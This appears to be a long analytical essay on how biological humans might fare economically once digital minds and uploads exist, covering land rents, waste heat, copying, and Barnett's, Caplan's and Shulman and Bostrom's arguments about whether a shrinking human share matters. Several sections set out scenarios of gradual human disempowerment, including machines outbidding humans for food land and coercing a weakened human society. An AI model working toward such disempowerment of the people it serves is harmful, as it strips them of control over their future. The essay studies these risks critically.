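Suppose the land that feeds one person rents for $50 a year, which is 0.1% of that person's $50,000 income. The rent rises with total wealth at 25% a year, while the person's income grows at 20%. After t years:

rent ÷ income = 0.001 × e^(0.05 × t)

The rent takes up 1% of the person's income after 46 years, 10% after 92 years and all of it after about 138 years, by which time the income has grown a trillionfold.

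If human income keeps pace with human wealth, this ratio depends only on the human share of all wealth. Rent takes all of human income once that share has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, however rich people have become in other goods. If humans begin with 99% of all wealth, as in the earlier table, total wealth at first grows only slightly faster than human wealth, so rent takes about 230 years to reach that point instead of 138.

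The outcome changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | When rent takes the whole income |
|---|---|
| None | After 138 years |
| Food needs a tenth of the land | After 184 years |
| People own the land that feeds them | Never, unless they sell it |
| Machines leave farmland alone, so its rent rises no faster than human income | Never |
| Growth ends for everyone after 50 years | Never, and rent stays at 1.2% of income |

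The most doubtful assumption is that farm rents keep pace with total wealth. Korinek's formula builds this in, because the fixed resource earns the same share of output however plentiful everything else becomes. But rents did not keep up with the new fortunes of the Industrial Revolution, which is why Europe's landowners fell so far behind.

Forecasts of scarcity also have a poor record. Bostrom (2009) notes that *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. But farmers grew more food on each field, and birth rates fell as people grew richer. Better farming could help again, but digital minds might not make fewer copies of themselves as they grew richer.

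There is also a limit to how much farming can improve. In the example, a single tenfold improvement delays the squeeze by only 46 years. To prevent it permanently, the land needed per person would have to shrink by 5% every year. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, and sunlight at ground level averages somewhat under 200 watts per square metre, so even perfect conversion of sunlight into food would take more than half a square metre per person. Factories could make food from electricity brought in from elsewhere, but people would then have to pay more for that electricity than it was worth for running computers.

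### Owning the field

Someone who owns the field that feeds them doesn't need to worry about rising land rents, so land is a good hedge against expensive food even if it is a poor way to keep up with the richest investors. Similarly, a cheap house gives its owner somewhere to live even if it returns less than every other investment.

The danger is that owners will sell their land. If investments return 26% a year and the rent on a plot rises 25% a year, a plot that rents for $50 a year is worth $5,000. An owner who sells it, invests the money and spends 6% of the fund each year can spend $300 in the first year, six times the rent. But after about 36 years, the rent on the plot exceeds what the seller can spend each year. The buyer may be a digital mind that spends less and can wait for the rent to rise.

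Korinek therefore lists among possible policies a "human reservation", in which humans would hold restricted property rights in scarce resources. A ban on selling those rights to machines would work like the old fee tail, which kept land in a family. He also suggests paying everyone a regular subsistence income, or steering research towards technologies that help people. A fixed dollar payment would fail for the same reason as the seller's fund, so the payment would have to rise with the price of food.

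A reservation could also set a minimum for the human share of income. If land always earned 10% of all income and humans never sold any, their share could never fall below 10%, even if they saved nothing. It would approach zero only if machines found resources that humans didn't own, or ways to produce more with less land.

Land owned by other humans doesn't protect a person who has none, though. Most people now buy their food from farms that somebody else owns, and in the example they would be tenants. Even if they starved, the human share of wealth would stay the same, because their rent would go to other humans.

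The demand that drives up rents might also come from humans. The blog post *Ascended Economy?* imagines companies that mine ore, build railways and sell only to one another. It argues that the first companies had to serve human customers and later ones had to serve those companies, so the chain should lead back to people unless a closed loop forms by accident. But as output grows, some of the demand could become absurd. The post gives the example of glacier water from Pluto, sold to rich people who can't think of anything better to buy. A fleet built to fetch that water could take up farmland, just as a freed robot's data centre could.

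### Cities, sunlight and heat

Hanson expected uploads to crowd into a few hot cities, which would leave most other land alone. The crowding is plausible because fast minds would find long-distance communication slow. A signal takes at least 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, which would feel like 33 seconds to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson also thought that such an upload's robot body, if it had one, would stand about two millimetres tall. Uploads like these would have little use for a distant wheat field as living space, so its rent might not follow total wealth.

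However, Hanson made an exception for the energy, raw materials and cooling that the cities would need, without saying how much that would be. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a trillion uploads ran at a thousand times human speed on hardware that used as much energy per thought as a brain, they would need 20,000 terawatts, compared with the 20 or so that people use today. To supply that, solar farms averaging 20 watts per square metre would have to cover about a billion square kilometres, nearly seven times the Earth's land area.

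Nuclear power would spare the land but heat the planet, because nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes the Earth's ability to release waste heat as the hardest physical limit to engineer around. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so another 20,000 terawatts of heat would add about 17%. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about 4%, or more than 10°C, to release the extra heat, before counting effects such as melting ice.

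Hanson's scenario therefore requires hardware far more efficient than a brain, or fewer or slower uploads. If efficiency improved a hundredfold, the trillion uploads would use 200 terawatts. Generating that much power with nuclear plants would warm the Earth by only about 0.1°C, while solar farms would cover an area the size of Canada. Farming could continue in either case, but if the uploads then multiplied a hundredfold, the original problem would return.

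Owning land doesn't protect anyone from a hotter climate. A machine company has to pay a farmer for his field, but it can ruin his crop with waste heat and owe him nothing unless a law makes it pay for that heat. A tax or limit on heat would do more for people on Earth than reserving land for them, and it would give industry a reason to move into space.

80,000 Hours expects the pressure on land and energy to shift to space, since sunlight and minerals are more abundant there and computer chips have little need to be on Earth. Fast minds might prefer to stay because of communication delays. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which an upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience as more than 20 minutes each way. Slower work would probably leave first. If most machines did leave, as in Moravec's scenario, food could stay cheap, but the human share of wealth could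 still collapse because humans would own little of what the machines built in space.

### Copies and the common pool

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats population growth as the main threat to the wealth humans would gain from owning capital. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary, gives his argument. Once machines replace workers, humans who own capital become very wealthy. But if each new mind receives resources from a common pool, selection favours whoever multiplies fastest, and the population grows until resources run short. Bostrom thinks this would eventually happen even without copying, but copying would make it happen much faster.

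Suppose a government splits a fixed share of output equally among all minds, and each mind at first receives 50 times what a biological human needs. Output grows 25% a year and the number of minds grows 30%. The payment then shrinks by about 5% a year, and after 78 years it is too small to support a human. A digital mind that needs a hundredth as much could live on the payment for another 92 years, so copying might continue long after humans began to go hungry.

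The summary says parents could prevent this by providing for their offspring from their own resources. A reader in the discussion *Superintelligence 18* similarly proposed that all copies of one person form a "citizen unit" with a fixed vote and one basic income. A unit of a thousand copies would then have to divide the same payment a thousand ways. Another reader objected that copies range from exact duplicates to something like a child, and that somebody would have to decide when a copy could leave and claim its own income.

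Bostrom also describes a world where most humans are idle rentiers who "eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by anti-aging medicine and other advanced technology they can't afford. The reading group's organizer thought this unlikely, because humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept it safe from theft and trickery, and didn't multiply too much themselves. That is reasonable for manufactured goods, but in the rent example a family could do all three and still lose its food supply. It would also need to own land or be able to count on farm rents staying low.

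### When growth stops

No economy can grow forever. Barnett calculates that if productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, also consider endless exponential growth physically impossible and expect limits such as land or energy to eventually constrain production.

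Settling space would only postpone this. One reader in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion suggested that humans could spread through the universe faster than their population grew. Another replied that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. After t years of expansion, cubic growth adds 3 ÷ t of the volume each year, which is 5% after 60 years and 1% after 300.

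Once total wealth stops growing, humans could no longer get richer while their share shrank. They could live on a small share indefinitely if it held steady. But if it kept falling by 1.5% a year because they saved less than digital minds, the amount they owned would halve every 46 years.

How much a share is worth depends on how large the economy is when growth stops. If it ends up using all the sunlight Earth absorbs, a human share of one thousandth would give each of eight billion people 15 kilowatts, about six times today's average use. A share of one millionth would give each person 15 watts, which is less than a body needs to stay alive. If the economy instead captured the Sun's entire output, even a billionth would give each person about 48 megawatts, or 19,000 times today's average. People couldn't use all that energy on Earth, because doing so would release about three times as much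 heat as the planet now absorbs from the Sun.

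## Whether a shrinking share would be a loss

Suppose biological humans keep their property, food stays cheap, nobody attacks them, and each generation is much richer than the last. Suppose also that they own a thousandth of all wealth, and that their grandchildren will own a smaller share. Whether they have lost anything depends on what they wanted the wealth for.

### What a share buys

Health and comfort depend mostly on absolute wealth. A cancer drug works just as well for a patient whose species owns a thousandth of the economy as for one whose species owns all of it. The exceptions are goods in fixed supply, such as farmland, whose prices can rise as machines' incomes grow.

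Status is different, because one person can rise only if someone else falls. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls the pleasure people take in it "structurally scarce". But the loss would depend largely on whom people compare themselves with. Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, expected poverty to hurt uploads' pride less than it hurts poor people today, since most uploads would be poor. By the same logic, humans who compared themselves only with other humans wouldn't care how rich the machines were. If they compared themselves with all minds, they would fall behind only once their share was very small. With eight billion humans and a trillion uploads, the average human would still be about 25% richer than the average upload if humans owned 1% of everything, but would have only about an eighth as much if they owned 0.1%.

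Humans' security depends partly on their share of wealth, because the cost of defence depends on how much a potential attacker can spend. Suppose humans are safe if they spend a tenth of what digital minds spend on weapons, and digital minds spend 1% of their wealth on weapons each year. When humans own 10% of all wealth, defence costs them about 0.9% of their wealth a year. At a share of 1% it costs about 10%, and at 0.1% it costs almost everything they have. A smaller share is also less worth stealing, but Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that a society left far behind in growth could end up powerless in a conflict, and that coercing it might then take few enough resources to be tempting.

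Influence over the long-run future depends almost entirely on share of wealth. Someone with enough money can probably keep one forest wild, but to keep half the galaxy wild they would have to outbid everyone who wants to build there. Doubling everyone's wealth wouldn't help, because the rival bidders would have twice as much too.

### Caplan's comfortable future

Caplan thinks it is strange to call rich humans marginalized. On Econlib, he imagines foragers and subsistence farmers who own 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Even if none of them ran a company, he says, they would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. Robots would dominate humans only in the sense that ordinary workers dominate shareholders. In his reply to Hanson, he asks whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars themselves.

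This is a good answer to people who mind that humans would no longer do the work. Hanson had heard that complaint at his talks, and he wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had used words like "marginalized" to acknowledge it. But he also wrote that humans could own most of the upload economy "for a while", and Caplan's examples leave out that qualification.

In the earlier case, humans begin with 99% of all wealth and machine-owned wealth grows five percentage points faster. Humans own Caplan's 90% after about 48 years, half after 92 and 10% after 136. A family whose stake in a company fell in the same way could at first choose the board alone, would then need allies, and would finally have to accept whatever board the other shareholders chose, even if its dividends rose every year. Caplan's comparison therefore shows that humans could be comfortable, but they would stop being "ultimately in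 charge" at some point as their share fell.

He may still be right about the age of uploads. Hanson expected it to last a year or two, which is too short for greater thrift to reduce the human share much.

Humans might also lose control while they still owned most of the wealth. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Those kings often kept their palaces, so the example counts against Caplan's claim about control but not his claim about comfort.

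This comfort also applies only to humans who own something. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* restates Caplan's slogan, "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, and points out that this was Karl Marx's vision.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett accepts that the share will fall but questions whether that would be a loss. In a 2024 comment on Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, he complained that the word "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. Humans might receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well and not be mistreated, or AIs might keep them poor and oppressed. He thought the first future was "OK" and more or less the default outcome. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction,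 though he considered both outcomes significant.

Barnett later developed this into a moral argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans who lose share through peaceful trade and growth are not victims of theft.
2. The material a mind runs on should not decide whether it may own property.
3. Parents accept that their children will grow up, take on the freedoms of adults and perhaps become powerful.
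4. Advanced artificial minds will have preferences that matter morally.
5. Therefore a peaceful fall in the human share is not bad in itself.

His first premise applies only to peaceful transitions, and he doesn't count a transition as peaceful if AIs steal human wealth or heat the atmosphere until people die. In the remaining cases, growth comes from machines that create new wealth and keep some of it, which doesn't seem to rob anyone.

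However, voluntary trades can still leave everyone worse off if people value the human share. Suppose each of eight billion people can earn $1,000 by selling an asset to a digital mind. Each sale slightly reduces human influence over the future, a loss that every person values at a ten-thousandth of a cent. The seller gains $1,000 and loses almost nothing, but the sale costs all eight billion people a total of $8,000. If everyone sells, each person ends up $7,000 worse off by their own standards. Barnett observes that eighteenth-century aristocrats often did well individually out of industry and had no single interest in preserving their class. But they could still have failed, as a group, to protect something they cared about.

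Barnett's second premise is strongest for uploads. If an upload thinks and feels exactly as a woman did before her scan, it seems arbitrary to let her own a house but forbid the upload to own one. Shulman and Bostrom support a similar principle, that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status whatever they run on. But they add that equal status need not mean equal treatment in every respect. Digital minds are easier to copy, for example, which may justify different rules on reproduction. Humans could therefore accept Barnett's premise and still limit the wealth or votes of anyone who can make a thousand copies of themselves overnight.

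To defend the third premise, Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them, and who forcibly rewrite the child's mind if it develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks AI developers plan to do much the same to artificial minds. The example is a powerful argument against creating contented servants, but it gives weaker support to the claim that humans should welcome successors, because people can also avoid making servants by not making such minds at all.

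The comparison with children has another weakness. When parents die, their wealth usually passes to their children, so the human share doesn't change. In Barnett's scenario, the living children of biological humans lose share too. Few parents who are content for their daughter to succeed them would be equally content to see a more productive stranger crowd her out. For them, the analogy works only if they also count the stranger as their child.

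The fourth premise could be false. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is how far beings get what they want, so he doesn't need to show that machines are conscious. He also finds it unlikely that advanced AIs would care only about something monotonous such as computing digits of pi. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings matter would need more evidence.

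### Loyalty, values and surrender

People may be entitled to favour their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this defence, citing the philosopher Bernard Williams, and note that states already give more generously to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But they caution that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other races. They also point out that if loyalty depends on social ties, it may not favour humans, because someone's AI assistant could be a larger part of their life than a human on the other side of the world.

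Barnett's critics can also reply from his own moral theory. If preferences matter, then so does the widespread preference that human descendants should control the future, and nobody has to justify that preference for it to count. The preferences of trillions of digital minds would outweigh it once those minds existed, but until then there may be only human preferences to consult. Shulman and Bostrom report a related argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, that humans have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh their own. One possible defense is that people owe nothing to beings who might never exist. Shulman and Bostrom object that, on a strict version of that view, nobody would have a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations either.

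Critics also worry that the successors may not share human values. Barnett answers in the 2024 discussion that humans are only partly aligned with random strangers, and that AIs trained on human data could be about as close to us as strangers are. That may be true of the first generation, but in a competitive economy wealth ends up with the minds that save most, copy themselves most profitably and spend least on frills. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would replace the values of today's electorates with whatever reproduces best in the very short run. This is as much a problem for uploads as for artificial agents, because competition can make the later copies of a kind person less kind.

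Barnett also suggested that people could widen their moral circle until sharing control no longer troubled them. Duvenaud asked whether this was "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over", and if so, whether he could have all of Barnett's stuff. By this reasoning, victims could make any conquest or burglary acceptable by redefining their interests to match the winner's.

The joke is a little unfair, because Barnett has a reason for including AIs that doesn't depend on their winning. He thinks they will be the kind of mind that deserves freedom, and he would presumably say so even if they were losing. Duvenaud's objection does work against the weaker claim that people should stop minding because they will feel better once they stop.

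### Minds that need less

Barnett's first premise relies on property rights, which protect humans as well as machines. Shulman and Bostrom raise a moral claim that could override those rights. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more wellbeing out of the same resources than a human can. A digital mind might qualify because it is cheap to run, because it experiences centuries of life in a year, or because its designers gave it intense pleasures or easily satisfied wishes.

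In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If those minds also ran at a thousand times human speed on the same energy, they would live 120,000 subjective months. A simple utilitarian who counted each of those months equally would have to give the energy to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on such a view, humans should eventually give up everything and perish.

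Most people aren't simple utilitarians, but many believe that public money should go where it does the most good. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud predicted that people would come to see keeping a "legacy human" as an irresponsible use of resources that could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. A human minority living on welfare payments would be especially vulnerable to this reasoning. The smaller its holdings became, the more it would depend on the majority's belief in property or loyalty.

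Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise, and compare three ways of dividing all resources:

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

C is about 99.99% as good as B to someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the economy so large. They therefore think both sides should prefer a higher chance of C to a gamble between A and B.

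How good C would be for humans depends on how large the economy becomes. If humanity held 0.01% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, each person would have less energy than the average person uses now, but the same share of the Sun's entire output would give each person about a quarter of the energy all of humanity uses today.

Even then, the 90% figure holds only if people run out of things to want. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount to human welfare. The Sun's whole output is about 13 tenfold increases above today's use. With only 0.01% of that output, humans would still get nine of those increases, or about 69% of the welfare gain. For someone who values influence in proportion to share, C is worth only 0.01% of A.

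Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several possible minimums, each of which they thought had a weaker case than the one before. Everyone should at least have a "fantastically good life". Everyone might also get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which adds up to 0.0008% for eight billion people. Or present-day humanity might control about 10% of it, widely distributed, which is 12,500 times as much. They also thought that past generations should perhaps benefit equally. Since roughly 100 billion people have died, the living would then receive less than a tenth of humanity's portion.

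All these bargains are easier to make than to keep. Digital minds can't object to C before they exist, but they might later regard even 0.01% as a waste. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, much as people now support the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family at considerable expense.

Barnett's case of the engineered child applies here too, since somebody would have designed the minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a light preference for respecting human holdings needn't cause it any inner conflict. Giving a mind that preference seems much easier to defend than designing one for lifelong service, because the mind could still spend almost all its time and wealth as it liked.

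They also propose asking whether a rule would seem fair if it applied to humans. Suppose people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit this, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's upkeep. By this test, a similar limit on digital minds would be fair, even if it helped preserve the human share.

### Who counts as human

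All of this assumes that people agree on which fortunes count as human. Caplan complains on Econlib that Hanson calls uploads "descendants", a word that Caplan says he and nearly everyone else would use for biological humans. Caplan (2016) predicts that most people, and therefore their legal systems, would not see uploads as human. Bostrom and Shulman think an upload can be conscious and that the person scanned can survive as the upload, much as someone survives a coma and wakes up.

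The size of the share can depend greatly on which groups are counted. Suppose biological humans own 10% of all wealth, people who have uploaded themselves own another 10%, extra copies of those people own 20%, uploads of people who have died own 5%, and artificial minds trained on human culture own the remaining 55%. In the last column of the table, we assume that all digital wealth then grows five percentage points a year faster than biological wealth.

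| Who counts as human | Human share now | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans only | 10% | 0.9% |
| Also people who uploaded themselves | 20% | 12% |
| Also their extra copies | 40% | 34% |
| Also uploads of the dead | 45% | 39% |
| Also artificial minds trained on human culture | 100% | 100% |

The share tends to zero only under the first definition. Under the three middle definitions, it levels off because the uploads keep pace with the artificial minds.

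A woman might upload her mind and then copy it. If the upload is her, her money still belongs to a human. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one, but for wealth the answer hardly matters while all the copies remain recognizably her. After many generations of selection for thrift and hard work, the copies might have less in common with her than her biological neighbours do.

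Whether people see an upload's wealth as a loss to humanity may also depend on whether they think the upload is the original person. If a scan preserved a woman's mind at her death, her son might be delighted that she kept her savings and not see them as a loss. If a company instead built a replica from her letters and videos, he might feel that a stranger was spending his inheritance. Both cases would look the same in a table of wealth ownership.

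An artificial mind trained on human culture has no human past, but it may know more human history, jokes and moral arguments than any person. Whether its wealth should count towards the human share depends on why that share matters. If the concern is the welfare of people now alive, wealth held by an artificial mind or a stranger's upload helps them only if it is spent on them. If the concern is that the future should reflect human values, a kind artificial mind may be a better owner of wealth than a ruthless upload.

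Barnett suggests that people could adapt by uploading and joining the digital minds. This is a way to stop falling behind for someone who believes she would survive the scan, but not for someone who believes she would die and leave behind a convincing imitation. It is not obvious that any experiment could settle which of them is right, since the upload would say it had survived either way.

A biological human could refuse to upload, but refusing might become expensive. If a hospital for living bodies costs $1 billion a year and serves a million patients, each pays $1,000. If nine in ten of them upload and the hospital's costs stay the same, the rest pay $10,000 each. Farms, schools and towns built for bodies could face the same problem. Bostrom and Shulman worry that employers, friends, family and religious authorities will pressure people to modify their minds, and the same groups could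 pressure someone to upload. If food also came to cost more than a biological human's income, while an upload could live on a hundredth as much, she would have to upload or starve.

Bostrom and Shulman's first minimum is a fantastically good life for everyone, which includes such "posthuman" paths as an option. To keep them optional, somebody would have to guarantee food, medicine and housing for people who chose not to become posthuman, and the cost per person might rise as their numbers fell.
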